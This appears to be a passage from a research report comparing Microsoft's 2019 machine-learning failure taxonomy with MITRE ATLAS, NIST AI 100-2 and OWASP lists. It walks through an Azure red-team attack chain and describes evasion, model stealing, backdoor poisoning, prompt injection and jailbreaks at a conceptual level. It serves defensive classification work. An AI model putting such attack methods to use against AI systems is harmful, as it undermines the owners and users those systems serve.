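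MITRE added four more cases in November and December 2020, all reported by people outside the two lead organisations. In one, researchers at the University of California, Berkeley copied the translation services of Google, Microsoft and Systran. They used the copies to find inputs that made Google's and Systran's websites mistranslate words or drop whole sentences.

### One attack, step by step

The Azure exercise shows how an attack combines several techniques. The team wanted to disrupt the service, and MITRE's page describes five steps. In the table's middle column, reconnaissance, the valid account and the two kinds of evasion come from that page. The match for finding the model file and all the matches to ATLAS are based on the definitions.

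| What the team did | Threat Matrix draft, October 2020 | ATLAS, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Gathered information about the target model | Reconnaissance | Reconnaissance (AML.TA0002) |
| Logged in with a valid account | Valid Accounts | Valid Accounts (AML.T0012) |
| Found the model file and the necessary training data | ML Model Discovery | Discover AI Artifacts (AML.T0007) |
| Searched methodically for altered inputs that fooled the model, without touching the live service | Offline Evasion | Craft Adversarial Data (AML.T0043) |
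| Sent those inputs to the live service through an exposed interface | Online Evasion | Evade AI Model (AML.T0015) |

Under the 2019 list, the whole exercise would count as a perturbation attack. That label describes what went wrong with the model but leaves out the account and the model file. An analyst reading the chain can see that Microsoft might have stopped the attack by controlling accounts or files more tightly, even if the model remained easy to fool.

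Unlike the Proofpoint researchers, the team had the actual model, so it did not need to build a copy. But both attacks included a stage in which the attackers experimented where the target's owner could not see them. MITRE later made this stage a separate tactic.

### How the matrix became ATLAS

In spring 2021, Cardiff University, Citadel AI, McAfee, Palo Alto Networks and others joined Microsoft and MITRE to release version 2.0 under the name ATLAS. Christina Liaghati of MITRE said the project needed a stronger name so that more people would adopt it (Eidson, *MITRE ATLAS Takes on AI System Theft*). By then MITRE credited the project to itself, Microsoft and 16 other organisations.

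The ATLAS website opened in June 2021. MITRE (2021) counted 16 tactics in the new version, compared with seven in the draft. MITRE imported 14 of them from ATT&CK, and the other two were specific to machine learning. One, now called AI Model Access, covers gaining access to a model. The other, now called AI Attack Staging, covers preparing an attack on the model, for example by training a copy. AI Attack Staging includes much of the model stealing that the draft had put under Reconnaissance.

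MITRE also relaxed the rule about production systems. MITRE's *ATLAS*, a later description in the matrix's old repository, says ATLAS also draws on what academic research has shown to be possible. Since September 2025, MITRE has labelled techniques by the strength of the evidence. "Feasible" means a technique has worked in research, "demonstrated" means it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and "realized" means an attacker has used it in a real incident. Inclusion in ATLAS is therefore weaker evidence of a practical threat than inclusion in the 2020 matrix was meant to be, but readers can now check a technique's label. In the July 2026 release, Evade AI Model is labelled "realized", while working out a model's general family is labelled "feasible".

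### The current release

MITRE now numbers ATLAS releases by year and month, so the July 2026 release is 2026.07. Its file also has a format version, 6.0.0, which describes the data layout and is easy to mistake for the release number. The July release has 16 tactics. The latest full set of counts is for the May release. AICSR's *MITRE ATLAS* counted 101 techniques in MITRE's May file, and CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS* reports 57 case studies.

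| Release | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Case studies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0.0, June 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 | 13 |
| 5.0.0, September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 | 33 |
| 2026.05, May 2026 | 16 | 101 | 69 | 57 |

Some published totals are much higher because they include sub-techniques, which are more specific versions of a technique. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* (2026), for example, gives a total of 170 techniques by adding 69 sub-techniques to 101 techniques. Totals also go out of date quickly because releases are monthly. The July file contains at least one sub-technique that MITRE created after the May release.

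The number of tactics is the same in 2021 and 2026, but the set has changed. The dates in the July file suggest that MITRE kept its own two tactics from 2021 and rewrote the ones from ATT&CK, ten of them in January 2022 and four more between October 2023 and October 2025. The last to return was Lateral Movement, a behaviour Microsoft had mentioned when it announced the matrix five years earlier.

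Many names have changed too. Early ATLAS entries used "ML", as the matrix had, and MITRE has since replaced it with "AI" in the names. MITRE missed a few uses in the descriptions, such as "modified ML artifacts" under Persistence. CIRCL has published copies of ATLAS data with the older names, so an analyst may see "Discover ML Model Ontology" in one tool and "Discover AI Model Ontology" in another. Both are names for AML.T0013, which began as "Reveal ML Ontology" in the 2020 draft.

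In April 2026, MITRE split ATT&CK's Defense Evasion tactic into Stealth and Defense Impairment, but ATLAS still had Defense Evasion in July. The 2020 draft described the matrix as "not yet part of" ATT&CK, and ATLAS has remained a separate catalogue. But in October 2026, MITRE added techniques to ATT&CK that focus on or use AI, so analysts may now need to check both.

### Three techniques traced from 2020

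The draft matrix had no identifiers. MITRE's current file dates the entries for all three techniques below to 13 May 2021, so a citation from 2020 can only refer to them by name.

**Evasion Attack** became Evade ML Model and then Evade AI Model, with the identifier AML.T0015. The definition has changed little. In 2020 it described inputs that stop a model from "positively identifying the data sample", and it now describes data that stops a model from "correctly identifying the contents". Both versions mention evading a "downstream task". MITRE has added deepfake images or voices that a system accepts as genuine.

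**Data Poisoning** is now Training Data Poisoning, AML.T0020, though MITRE still uses an earlier name, Poison Training Data, elsewhere in the same file. MITRE revised the entry in July 2026, and hardly any of the 2020 wording is left, but the idea is the same. An attacker changes data or labels, and can plant a weakness that a particular input later triggers.

**Pre-Trained ML Model with Backdoor** became AI Supply Chain Compromise, AML.T0010. The names have almost nothing in common, but both definitions cover hardware, data and its annotations, the software stack and the model itself. Both also end with the same sentence about how the attacker may need "secondary access" to complete the attack. The old name was misleading even in 2020, because a backdoored model was only one of the cases the definition covered.

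A technique's identifier is easier to follow than its name, but its meaning can change between releases, so a precise citation needs both the identifier and the release. In early data from MITRE's website, AML.T0018 was called Backdoor ML Model and covered models that behave normally until a trigger appears. It was later renamed Manipulate AI Model and also covers malicious code hidden in a model file.

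### Microsoft's part since 2020

After the launch, Microsoft used the catalogue as well as contributing to it. Siva Kumar told Eidson in 2021 that Microsoft was automating parts of ATLAS with an open-source tool it had recently released, and was using it to assess its own critical AI systems.

Microsoft's later contributions are harder to identify. It helped add generative AI to ATLAS in 2023 and was one of 16 companies in Secure AI, a project that MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense started in 2024. Cunningham and Dotter report that Secure AI helped develop or update more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques, 10 defences and 20 case studies, including many for language models and AI agents. They thank the companies together and do not say which company proposed what.

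The newer entries therefore differ from the Azure and Edge AI cases, which have Microsoft's name on them. Microsoft may have proposed some of the 45, but its membership in a group of 16 does not show which. Without a more specific record, such as a credit in a release note, none of them counts as documented borrowing from Microsoft.

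## NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy: borrowed terms or common sources

NIST released its first taxonomy of attacks on machine learning on 30 October 2019, shortly before Microsoft's list came out in November. NIST's taxonomy covered five of Microsoft's eleven intentional failures, and its replacement, AI 100-2, covers eight. AI 100-2 credits academic surveys, not Microsoft, for its categories, and earlier research accounts for all eight matches.

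### NISTIR 8269, the draft that came before Microsoft's list

Tabassi, Burns and colleagues (2019) wrote NIST's first draft, *A Taxonomy and Terminology of Adversarial Machine Learning* (NISTIR 8269), to give researchers and practitioners a standard set of terms. Elham Tabassi worked at NIST, and the other four authors worked for MITRE at NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE). Ten more people from MITRE reviewed the text. MITRE staff were therefore classifying attacks on machine learning a year before MITRE and Microsoft released the Threat Matrix.

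Tabassi and colleagues drew on existing surveys of the field instead of trying to invent categories. They searched for surveys, read more than a dozen, and kept the terms that seemed most common. When definitions conflicted, they preferred recent, general and widely used ones. Their glossary has 104 terms with references, but they warned that the references do not "assign originator credit". The draft is therefore good evidence of which terms were in common use by 2019, but readers can infer little from it about who coined them.

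The main sources for NIST's 2019 taxonomy were five surveys from 2018. Siva Kumar and colleagues also cite one of these, *Adversarial Attacks and Defences* by Anirban Chakraborty and four co-authors, so the two 2019 texts share at least one source.

The draft divides attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while attacks on a trained model are either evasion or "oracle" attacks, in which the attacker sends queries and learns from the answers. The oracle attacks are extraction (which Microsoft calls model stealing), inversion and membership inference. The draft also lists the physical world as a possible target. It has no entry for reprogramming, backdoors, the supply chain, malicious providers or software dependencies.

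Neither NIST's draft nor Microsoft's list shows any sign of borrowing from the other. Microsoft had a first version of its list in 2018, and its names for evasion and extraction differ from NIST's. The definitions of membership inference are close, but Tabassi and colleagues also include attacks that only reveal whether a data point came from the same distribution as the training data, an unusual extension that Siva Kumar and colleagues do not make. Borrowing was still possible in both directions. Microsoft could have used the draft, and NIST could have used an early version of the list, since Microsoft consulted standards organisations and governments before publishing.

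The draft also makes it harder to tell whose vocabulary the Threat Matrix follows. Microsoft and MITRE chose "evasion", which is in NIST's draft, over Microsoft's "perturbation", but chose "stealing", which is in Microsoft's list, over NIST's "extraction". Researchers were already using all four words.

### From NISTIR 8269 to AI 100-2

NIST accepted comments on the draft until 16 December 2019, which gave readers of Microsoft's new list a few weeks to suggest additions. A year later, NCCoE was still reviewing the comments. NIST never finished the draft and withdrew it on 8 March 2023, when it published the first draft of AI 100-2, by Alina Oprea, a researcher at Northeastern University, and Apostol Vassilev of NIST.

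None of the five people who wrote NIST's earlier draft wrote AI 100-2, but parts of their text appear in it. Both documents aim at "establishing a common language" for "the rapidly developing AML landscape", in sentences that are otherwise very similar, and their paragraphs on what the taxonomy excludes are also close. NIST evidently reused its own draft. No passage in AI 100-2 matches Microsoft's list as closely.

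| Edition | Date | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| NISTIR 8269, draft | October 2019 | Tabassi and four MITRE staff |
| AI 100-2 E2023, public draft | March 2023 | Oprea and Vassilev |
| AI 100-2 E2023, final | January 2024 | Oprea, Vassilev, Alie Fordyce and Hyrum Anderson |
| AI 100-2 E2025 | March 2025 | The same four, with Xander Davies and Maia Hamin |

The final version of the 2023 edition came out in 2024, so citations may give either year. The March 2025 edition is the latest finished one. NIST posted a corrected PDF in April 2025 and reported a further error in June, but has not replaced the edition.

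### How the 2025 edition classifies an attack

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks along five dimensions.

| Dimension | Possible values |
|---|---|
| Type of system | Predictive, such as an image classifier, or generative, such as a chatbot |
| Stage | Training or deployment |
| Attacker's goal | Availability breakdown, integrity violation or privacy compromise; for generative systems, also misuse |
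| Attacker's capabilities | For example, control of training data, the model or its source code, or the ability to send queries |
| Attacker's knowledge | White-box (full), grey-box (partial) or black-box (little or none) |

In the backdoor example in Microsoft's list, researchers trained a classifier of US street signs to mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign only if the sign had a special sticker on it. In NIST's terms, the system is predictive and the attacker's goal is an integrity violation. The attacker plants the backdoor during training and triggers it after deployment, so they need control of both the training data and the later input. Vassilev and colleagues call this backdoor poisoning. If the attacker could add training images but not choose their labels, the attack would fall under a separate entry, clean-label backdoor.

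Microsoft's list covers some of the same topics in less detail. Its column on access rules is a rough version of NIST's capabilities, and the list marks many of its examples as black-box or white-box. But the two frameworks define white-box differently. In Microsoft's list, Siva Kumar and colleagues require only that the attacker knows the algorithm or can read the source code, while in NIST's taxonomy, Vassilev and colleagues require full knowledge, including the training data and model architecture. An attack that Microsoft marks as white-box may therefore be grey-box in NIST's taxonomy.

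Each attack has an identifier that starts with NISTAML. Two digits stand for a goal or other broad group, as in NISTAML.02 for integrity violations, and three stand for an attack, as in NISTAML.022 for evasion. The system has some traps:

- Model poisoning has three identifiers (.011, .026 and .051), depending on whether it affects availability, integrity or the supply chain.
- Prompt injection has one identifier (.018) but appears under four goals.
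- Two identifiers for attacks on availability, .016 and .017, are in the body of the report but missing from the index.
- The error that NIST reported in June 2025 is on page x, where the index begins.

It is safest to cite the attack's name and the edition along with the identifier.

### Microsoft's 11 attacks in NIST's terms

The table below matches the attacks by their definitions, because NIST has not published a mapping to Microsoft's list. The numbers in brackets are NIST's identifiers without the prefix NISTAML.

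| 2019 failure | NISTIR 8269, October 2019 | AI 100-2, March 2025 | Result in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Perturbation attack | Evasion | Evasion (.022); Black-box Evasion (.025) | Renamed |
| 2. Poisoning attack | Poisoning | Data Poisoning (.013); Targeted Poisoning (.024); several others | Same name, split |
| 3. Model inversion | Inversion | Reconstruction (.032) | Renamed |
| 4. Membership inference | Membership Inference | Membership Inference (.033) | Same name |
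| 5. Model stealing | Extraction | Model Extraction (.031) | Renamed |
| 6. Reprogramming | None | None | Absent |
| 7. Adversarial example in the physical domain | Physical Domain, as a target | Evasion (.022) | Absorbed |
| 8. Malicious provider recovering training data | None | None | Absent |
| 9. Attacking the supply chain | None | Supply Chain Attacks (.05); Model Poisoning (.051) | Similar name |
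| 10. Backdoor | None | Backdoor Poisoning (.023); Clean-label Backdoor (.021) | Similar name |
| 11. Exploiting software dependencies | None | None | Absent |

Four of the eleven have nearly the same name in NIST's taxonomy, three have a different name, one is part of a larger category and three are absent.

The match for **model inversion** is the least exact. Vassilev and colleagues still use that name, but only for one reconstruction technique that produces images similar to the training data without recovering the data itself. Microsoft's entry is wider. In one of its examples, researchers used a model built from 332 people's answers to a survey about how they like their steak to infer whether each person had admitted to cheating on a partner. Vassilev and colleagues call this attribute inference and discuss it under reconstruction, but give it no identifier.

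Microsoft's list classifies all poisoning as a breach of integrity. Vassilev and colleagues count it as an attack on availability if it makes the whole model worse, and as an attack on integrity if it changes the results for a few chosen cases. A finding labeled only "poisoning" can't be placed in either of their categories without more information about the attacker's aim.

Vassilev and colleagues discuss **physical attacks** in the evasion section, under the term "physically realizable attacks." An analyst who translates a physical attack finding to NISTAML.022 should note that the attack worked on a real object, because the identifier doesn't show that.

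Vassilev and colleagues only partly cover the **malicious provider**. They consider that a cloud service training a model for a customer might build a backdoor into it, but they have no entry for a provider that recovers the customer's training data. The term "reconstruction" describes the result of such an attack but doesn't specify that a trusted supplier carried it out.

**Reprogramming** has no good equivalent in NIST's taxonomy. The misuse category doesn't fit because it covers attackers who get around restrictions imposed by the owner of a generative system. When researchers made an image classifier count squares, they changed its task without having to get around any such restriction.

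### "Privacy" and "confidentiality"

Siva Kumar and colleagues classify inversion, membership inference and model stealing as breaches of confidentiality. Vassilev and colleagues call the corresponding attacks privacy compromises. They acknowledge that "confidentiality" is the more common term in cybersecurity, but say AML researchers have tended to use "privacy" for leaks of both training data and information about the model.

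NIST did not do this in its 2019 draft, where "confidentiality violation" was the main category and "privacy violation" was a narrower one for attacks that reveal personal information. NIST's vocabulary has therefore moved further from Microsoft's since the list came out, which is slight evidence against borrowing. The original match was weak evidence for borrowing, because confidentiality, integrity and availability are standard terms in computer security.

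The change can mislead people who handle reports of attacks. In the 2025 edition, copying a company's credit-risk model through repeated queries counts as a privacy compromise, even if the attacker learns nothing about any borrower. A privacy officer who sees the label might look for a leak of personal data that never happened. Vassilev and colleagues explain in a footnote that "privacy violation" here means the loss of confidential information about the model.

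NIST's taxonomy also uses the term "data confidentiality", but more narrowly, to mean protecting data with cryptography during training. A model trained this way can still reveal information when people query it, so the term is not equivalent to Microsoft's "confidentiality".

The definitions of "integrity" also differ. Microsoft's definition concerns who can modify the system, so it fits evasion poorly. Vassilev and colleagues define an integrity violation as making the system perform badly against its intended objectives and produce what the attacker wants, a definition that easily covers evasion.

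### What NIST leaves out

Nine of Microsoft's 17 failures have no category in AI 100-2. They are the three absent attacks and all six unintentional failures.

In 2019, before Microsoft published its list, Tabassi and colleagues wrote for NIST that "unintentional factors", such as design flaws and biased data, were outside the scope of AML. Microsoft included "unintentional failures" because it wanted to put deliberate and accidental failures in one document, whereas NIST was summarising research on attackers.

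The 2019 glossary did define one related condition, "distribution drift", in which the data a model receives in use differ from its training data. This is close to Microsoft's "distributional shifts". Tabassi and colleagues took "distribution drift" from a 2018 survey by Nicolas Papernot and others and did not treat drift as an attack.

In the 2025 index, "Misaligned Outputs" (NISTAML.027) covers attacks that use indirect prompt injection to make a generative system serve the attacker's ends, for example by giving false summaries. Despite its name, the category does not include reward hacking that occurs without an attacker.

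Vassilev and colleagues also leave ordinary software attacks to existing cybersecurity taxonomies, which is why theirs omits software dependencies. An attack belongs in NIST's taxonomy if it exploits the way the system learns or responds to data, though the boundary is not always obvious. Using a buffer overflow in an image library to take over a server is outside the taxonomy. But if an attacker changes the code that supplies random numbers during training, so that the model becomes less accurate for certain classes, the attack counts as supply chain model poisoning.

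Scope does not explain the other two omissions, because reprogramming and the recovery of training data by a provider are both attacks on machine learning itself. Vassilev and colleagues give no reason for leaving them out, but they say the taxonomy covers the most widely studied and currently effective attacks, so they may have considered these two too obscure.

### Whom NIST credits

Vassilev and colleagues say they based their overall classification on two earlier frameworks. One is a 2018 survey by Battista Biggio and Fabio Roli, which was also a main source for the 2019 draft. The other is by Octavian Suciu and colleagues, whom they credit for its treatment of grey-box attacks. They say a framework by Antonio Emanuele Cinà and colleagues inspired their classification of poisoning. Oprea was one of Cinà's co-authors, so part of the taxonomy came from NIST's own team.

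The text of AI 100-2 does not mention Microsoft's 2019 list. The only entry under Siva Kumar's name in the references (filed under K) is the 2020 industry survey, which NIST cites in one sentence on poisoning. A missing citation is normally weak evidence against borrowing, but it counts for more here because Vassilev and colleagues cite more than 400 works and credit other frameworks.

NIST's taxonomy does cite ATLAS, but for incidents. These are several cases in which researchers evaded security products, and one in which someone submitted altered ransomware samples to the malware-scanning service VirusTotal to corrupt its classification. One of the evasion cases is the Proofpoint attack from the original Threat Matrix. Its inclusion is a documented borrowing from ATLAS, though the research was not Microsoft's. NIST also describes Microsoft's chatbot Tay, but cites a different source. It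 does not include Microsoft's own red team exercises on the Azure service and the Edge AI product.

Microsoft and NIST often cite the same research. For seven of the eleven attacks, NIST's 2025 references include at least one of the papers that Siva Kumar and colleagues used as an example.

| 2019 failure | Paper that both cite | What the researchers did |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation attack | Carlini and Wagner, 2018 | Altered speech recordings so that software transcribed different words |
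| Poisoning attack | Jagielski and colleagues, 2018 | Changed predicted doses of warfarin |
| Model inversion | Fredrikson and colleagues, 2015 | Reconstructed faces from a recognition model |
| Membership inference | Shokri and colleagues, 2017 | Worked out which records were in the training data |
| Model stealing | Tramèr and colleagues, 2016 | Copied models on commercial services |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Athalye and colleagues, 2017 | Made 3D-printed objects that fooled image recognition |
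| Backdoor | Gu and colleagues, 2017 | Trained a street sign classifier with a hidden trigger |

When Microsoft compiled its list in 2019, it used the warfarin paper, which Oprea and Biggio helped write. Oprea later co-wrote NIST's taxonomy, which credits a survey by Biggio. In this case, the two documents drew on the same people's ideas.

Athalye and colleagues printed a turtle that software classified as a rifle. Siva Kumar and colleagues mistakenly reversed this, describing a rifle that software classified as a turtle. If NIST had repeated the mistake, that would have been good evidence of borrowing, but Vassilev and colleagues cite the Athalye paper in NIST's taxonomy without mentioning either object.

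The 2025 edition names newer Microsoft research, such as Crescendo, a way of leading a chatbot towards forbidden output over several turns. NIST was evidently willing to credit Microsoft when it used the company's work.

### Hyrum Anderson's part

Hyrum Anderson contributed to the Threat Matrix while at Microsoft and later co-wrote two editions of NIST's taxonomy, AI 100-2. Anderson worked on the 2023 edition at the security company Robust Intelligence and on the 2025 edition at Cisco, which had bought that company.

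Anderson therefore knew the matrix well and could have brought ideas from it to NIST. But Anderson joined after the March 2023 draft, and NIST had used five of the shared categories since 2019. Microsoft's 2019 list does not name Anderson as an author or in its acknowledgements. The two rare categories that might have shown a link, reprogramming and the malicious provider, are missing from both the matrix and NIST's taxonomy.

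If Anderson's experience influenced the report, the clearest sign is its advice on overall security. Vassilev and colleagues recommend considering the full attack surface, including software, networks and storage. This resembles Microsoft's lesson that attackers combine attacks on a model with ordinary intrusion. One of the two papers they cite for this advice is *"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients"* (2023), which Anderson wrote with Giovanni Apruzzese and four others. That team identified 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 web pages that were hard for a commercial phishing detector to classify. The attackers had mostly used simple tricks such as cropping and blurring images.

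The idea may owe something to Anderson's years at Microsoft, but NIST credits later research by people at several organisations. AI 100-2 also states that its authors contributed equally, without specifying who wrote which part. Anderson's link to Microsoft makes borrowing possible, but it isn't enough to conclude that any particular term was probably borrowed.

### Verdicts

Backdoors and supply chain attacks are the most plausible borrowings from Microsoft, because NIST added them after Microsoft's list came out. However, both have an earlier source in *BadNets*, which Tianyu Gu and colleagues published in 2017 with the subtitle "Identifying vulnerabilities in the machine learning model supply chain". Siva Kumar and colleagues cite it in their entries for both attacks. Vassilev and colleagues cite a later version and credit it with the first backdoor poisoning attack. They do not repeat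 the details in Microsoft's supply chain entry, such as the 22 models in a public collection that had no hash (a digital fingerprint) for detecting tampering.

NIST's taxonomy omits reprogramming and the malicious provider, which also counts against the idea that NIST worked from Microsoft's list. The illustrative rates given earlier for reprogramming were that half of borrowers and 5% of independent compilers would include it. If those rates hold for both categories, and the two choices are independent, the omissions lower the probability of borrowing from 50% to about 22%.

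| Microsoft's terms | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation, poisoning, inversion, membership inference, stealing | Common source | NIST took these categories from academic surveys in 2019 |
| Adversarial example in the physical domain | Common source | Both cite earlier experiments with physical objects |
| Supply chain, backdoor | Common source | Both cite *BadNets* |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Common source | These are standard terms in computer security |
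| Reprogramming, malicious provider | No trace | NIST has no equivalent category |
| Software dependencies, all six unintentional failures | No trace | NIST excludes them from its scope |

The public comments on NIST's drafts could change some of these conclusions. Vassilev and colleagues thank the people who commented on their draft, without naming them, and call the references they suggested essential. Comments on both the 2019 draft and AI 100-2 are subject to release under the US Freedom of Information Act. If a comment shows that Microsoft proposed a category that NIST then added, that category would count as a documented borrowing.

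## OWASP lists and other companies' frameworks

OWASP's Machine Learning Security Top 10 opens with the same five attacks as Microsoft's 2019 list, in the same order. An earlier version also had an entry called "Neural Net Reprogramming", a name from Microsoft's threat modelling guidance. The shared order and name make borrowing probable, although OWASP gives no sources for the list. There is much less evidence of borrowing in OWASP's list for language model applications or in the frameworks of Google, the Coalition for Secure AI and Cisco.

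### The Machine Learning Security Top 10

OWASP volunteers began work on a list of machine learning risks before Microsoft published its own. An archived OWASP page describes a "Top 5 Machine Learning Risks" project, with news items from September 2017 to June 2018. The volunteers planned a new release every year, but the page's download section contains only "TBD". None of the project's five named contributors is among the ten people OWASP credits for the current list, so the old project probably had little influence on it.

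According to OWASP, Sagar Bhure and Shain Singh contributed the first version of the current list. Rob van der Veer, who founded OWASP's AI Exchange, is the third lead author. The entries are labeled 2023, but in July 2026 OWASP still described the list as a draft that changes frequently. A citation should therefore include the version number.

The version matters because OWASP has renamed four of the ten entries. Security Boulevard's *Reviewing the OWASP Machine Learning Top 10 Risks* (August 2023) has the older names, and version 0.3 has the newer ones. The last column of the table gives the closest headings in the threat modelling guidance by Marshall and colleagues, which follows the order of Microsoft's failure mode taxonomy.

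| Entry | Name in August 2023 | Name in version 0.3 | Closest heading in Microsoft's guidance, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ML01 | Adversarial Attack | Input Manipulation Attack | #1 Adversarial Perturbation |
| ML02 | Data Poisoning Attack | Unchanged | #2 Data Poisoning, in two variants |
| ML03 | Model Inversion Attack | Unchanged | #3 Model Inversion Attacks |
| ML04 | Membership Inference Attack | Unchanged | #4 Membership Inference Attack |
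| ML05 | Model Stealing | Model Theft | #5 Model Stealing |
| ML06 | Corrupted Packages | AI Supply Chain Attacks | #9 Attacking the ML Supply Chain; #11 on software dependencies |
| ML07 | Transfer Learning Attack | Unchanged | No exact match; #9 and #10 (backdoors) are nearest |
| ML08 | Model Skewing | Unchanged | A form of #2 |
| ML09 | Output Integrity Attack | Unchanged | None |
| ML10 | Neural Net Reprogramming | Model Poisoning | #6 Neural Net Reprogramming, in name only |

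In a transfer learning attack, the victim's system inherits bad behaviour from a model the attacker trained earlier. Model skewing is poisoning through feedback, as when a loan applicant sends a bank's model false records of past approvals. Microsoft's list has nothing like the output integrity attack, in which the model works correctly but someone changes its answer on the way to the user. OWASP's example is a hospital where an attacker alters the diagnoses a model produces.

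OWASP's stated scope includes "non-adversarial scenarios", such as poor security habits in engineering work. But all ten entries involve an attacker, so the list has no equivalent of Microsoft's six unintentional failures.

### The odds of the same order

Five attacks have 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120 possible orders, so if OWASP had arranged these five at random, the chance of matching Microsoft's order would have been 1 in 120. OWASP also put all five ahead of its other five entries. The chance of both happening at random is 1 in 10 × 9 × 8 × 7 × 6, or 1 in 30,240.

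Both figures overstate the case, because people who compile these lists have reasons for the order they choose. Many would start with evasion and poisoning, the best-known attacks. Inversion, membership inference and stealing all extract something from a working model, so it makes sense to group them. If everyone followed this plan, only the order of the last three would be random, and one independent list in six would match Microsoft's.

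The order varies more than that in real lists. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018), an earlier paper led by Siva Kumar, lists perturbation, poisoning, stealing and inversion, in that order. Marshall and colleagues' bug bar supplement starts with poisoning, stealing and inversion, and ends with perturbation and membership inference. Microsoft's *AI/ML systems adversarial threat modeling* puts stealing first, then evasion, inversion and poisoning. The security company Fox-IT, which reproduced published attacks, started with perturbation, followed by membership inference, inversion and poisoning. Even Microsoft's staff had no fixed order, so OWASP could easily have arrived at a different one.

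The scores in version 0.3 do not produce this order, so they do not support ranking by risk as an explanation for the match. OWASP scores how easily an attacker could exploit each weakness, with 5 as the easiest. Poisoning ranks second despite having the lowest score on the list, 3, while the five entries in the bottom half all score 5. However, OWASP warns that each set of scores is only a sample for one scenario.

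The match in order is stronger evidence of borrowing if few independent lists would use that order. Suppose, for illustration, that half of all borrowers would keep Microsoft's order. If one independent compiler in 120 would choose the same order, the match is 60 times as likely with borrowing as without it, and a reader who initially thought borrowing was 50% likely should raise that estimate to 98%. If one in six would choose it, the match is only three times as likely with borrowing, and the reader should raise the estimate to 75%.

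Neither calculation accounts for the possibility that Microsoft and OWASP both followed an older list. In January 2020, Adam Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that Microsoft's authors had combined previous work into a new set of attacks and failures. Siva Kumar and colleagues cite two surveys from 2018, one by Chakraborty's team and *Security Matters* by Guofu Li and others. If either survey lists the five attacks in this order, the order would not be good evidence of borrowing.

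### "Neural Net Reprogramming"

The old name of OWASP's tenth entry, "Neural Net Reprogramming", is a better clue to Microsoft's influence than the order. Marshall and colleagues used the same name as a heading in both companion documents. Siva Kumar and colleagues call the attack "Reprogramming ML system" in one table and "Reprogramming deep neural nets" in another, and the research paper behind their entry is titled *Adversarial Reprogramming of Neural Networks*. Someone could have shortened that title in the same way without seeing Microsoft's work. But in the threat modelling guidance, "Neural Net Reprogramming" comes directly after "Model Stealing", and the August 2023 version of OWASP's list had both names.

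OWASP may have taken the name from Microsoft, but it uses it for a different attack. Microsoft's attacker only sends a query and leaves the model unchanged, while OWASP's attacker changes the model's parameters, the numbers it learned in training. Under Microsoft's list, OWASP's attack would count as poisoning. OWASP gives the example of a bank whose model reads handwritten cheques. After the attack, the model reads a 5 as a 2, and the bank processes the wrong amount.

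"Model Poisoning" is therefore a more accurate name. OWASP's example still describes the model as "reprogrammed", apparently a leftover from the earlier version. This clue does not appear in the current headings.

The rest of OWASP's text shows little sign of copying:

- **Model theft.** Microsoft's attacker rebuilds a model by querying it, while OWASP defines the attack as gaining access to the model's parameters. The defences differ accordingly. Marshall and colleagues recommend returning rounded confidence scores, while OWASP recommends measures such as encryption, access controls and watermarks, which mainly protect the model's files.
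- **Membership inference.** OWASP defines this as manipulating the training data so that the model exposes sensitive information. That is a mistake, since the attacker only needs to find out whether a record was in the data. OWASP's own example, about financial records, does involve finding this out. Microsoft's list does not have the mistaken definition, so a document that repeats it probably relied on OWASP.
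- **Model inversion.** Both texts recommend access controls and checks on inputs, but these are standard defences. OWASP's second example is about an advertiser whose bots get past a bot detector, which is really evasion.

Version 0.3 does not mention Microsoft, but this is weak evidence against borrowing because OWASP left the references section of every entry empty. Van der Veer's other project, the AI Exchange, links to Microsoft's list, but there is no public record of whether OWASP consulted that list for the Top 10.

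OWASP and Microsoft share a common source for the five opening attacks, since researchers had described all of them before 2019. OWASP probably borrowed their order and the name "Neural Net Reprogramming". The likeliest source is the threat modelling guidance, because it has both, while the failure mode taxonomy has only the order. OWASP could also have found both in a later article based on the guidance.

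### The Top 10 for LLM Applications

OWASP's list for large language model (LLM) applications has less in common with Microsoft's. OWASP's *AI Security Overview*, part of its AI Exchange, maps eight of the ten entries in the list's 2026 edition to the AI threats the Exchange describes. An early version of the Exchange did the same for the first edition, published in 2023. The table combines both mappings and adds the closest failures from Microsoft's list, matched by comparing definitions.

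| 2026 entry | Place in the 2023 edition | Closest failure in Microsoft's 2019 list |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prompt Injection | 1 | None |
| 2. Sensitive Information Disclosure | 6 | Model inversion and membership inference, in part |
| 3. Excessive Agency | 8 | None |
| 4. Supply Chain | 5 | Attacking the supply chain; exploiting software dependencies |
| 5. Data and Model Poisoning | 3, as Training Data Poisoning | Poisoning attack; backdoor |
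| 6. Unbounded Consumption | 4, as denial of service | None |
| 7. Misinformation | 9, as Overreliance | None |
| 10. Improper Output Handling | 2, as Insecure Output Handling | None |

Two of the eight entries have a clear counterpart from 2019, one has a partial counterpart and five are new. Poisoning and supply chain attacks were already in research that Microsoft cited, so the verdict is that both come from a common source.

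Prompt injection resembles two of Microsoft's failures, perturbation and reprogramming, because all three can involve a crafted query. But prompt injection works through instructions, which the 2019 definitions do not mention. OWASP's early Exchange gave a jailbreak, in which a user talks a chatbot out of its safety rules, as an example of evasion. The current Exchange uses "evasion" for misleading a model with crafted data and "prompt injection" for misleading it with crafted instructions. An older OWASP finding labelled "evasion" may therefore belong under prompt injection today.

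**Sensitive information disclosure** is broader than the two Microsoft attacks listed beside it, inversion and membership inference. A language model can reveal private text from its training data in answer to an ordinary question. OWASP considers the two attacks "low to zero risks" for generative models and gives neither its own entry. To translate a disclosure finding into Microsoft's terms, an analyst needs to know how the information leaked.

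**Excessive agency** means a model has more freedom or power to act than it should. The nearest failure in Microsoft's list is "side effects", which concerns how a system pursues its goal rather than the permissions developers gave it. The resemblance is too loose to suggest borrowing.

**Unbounded consumption** covers attacks that overload a model or run up its owner's bill. Siva Kumar and colleagues treated availability only as something that other attacks could damage.

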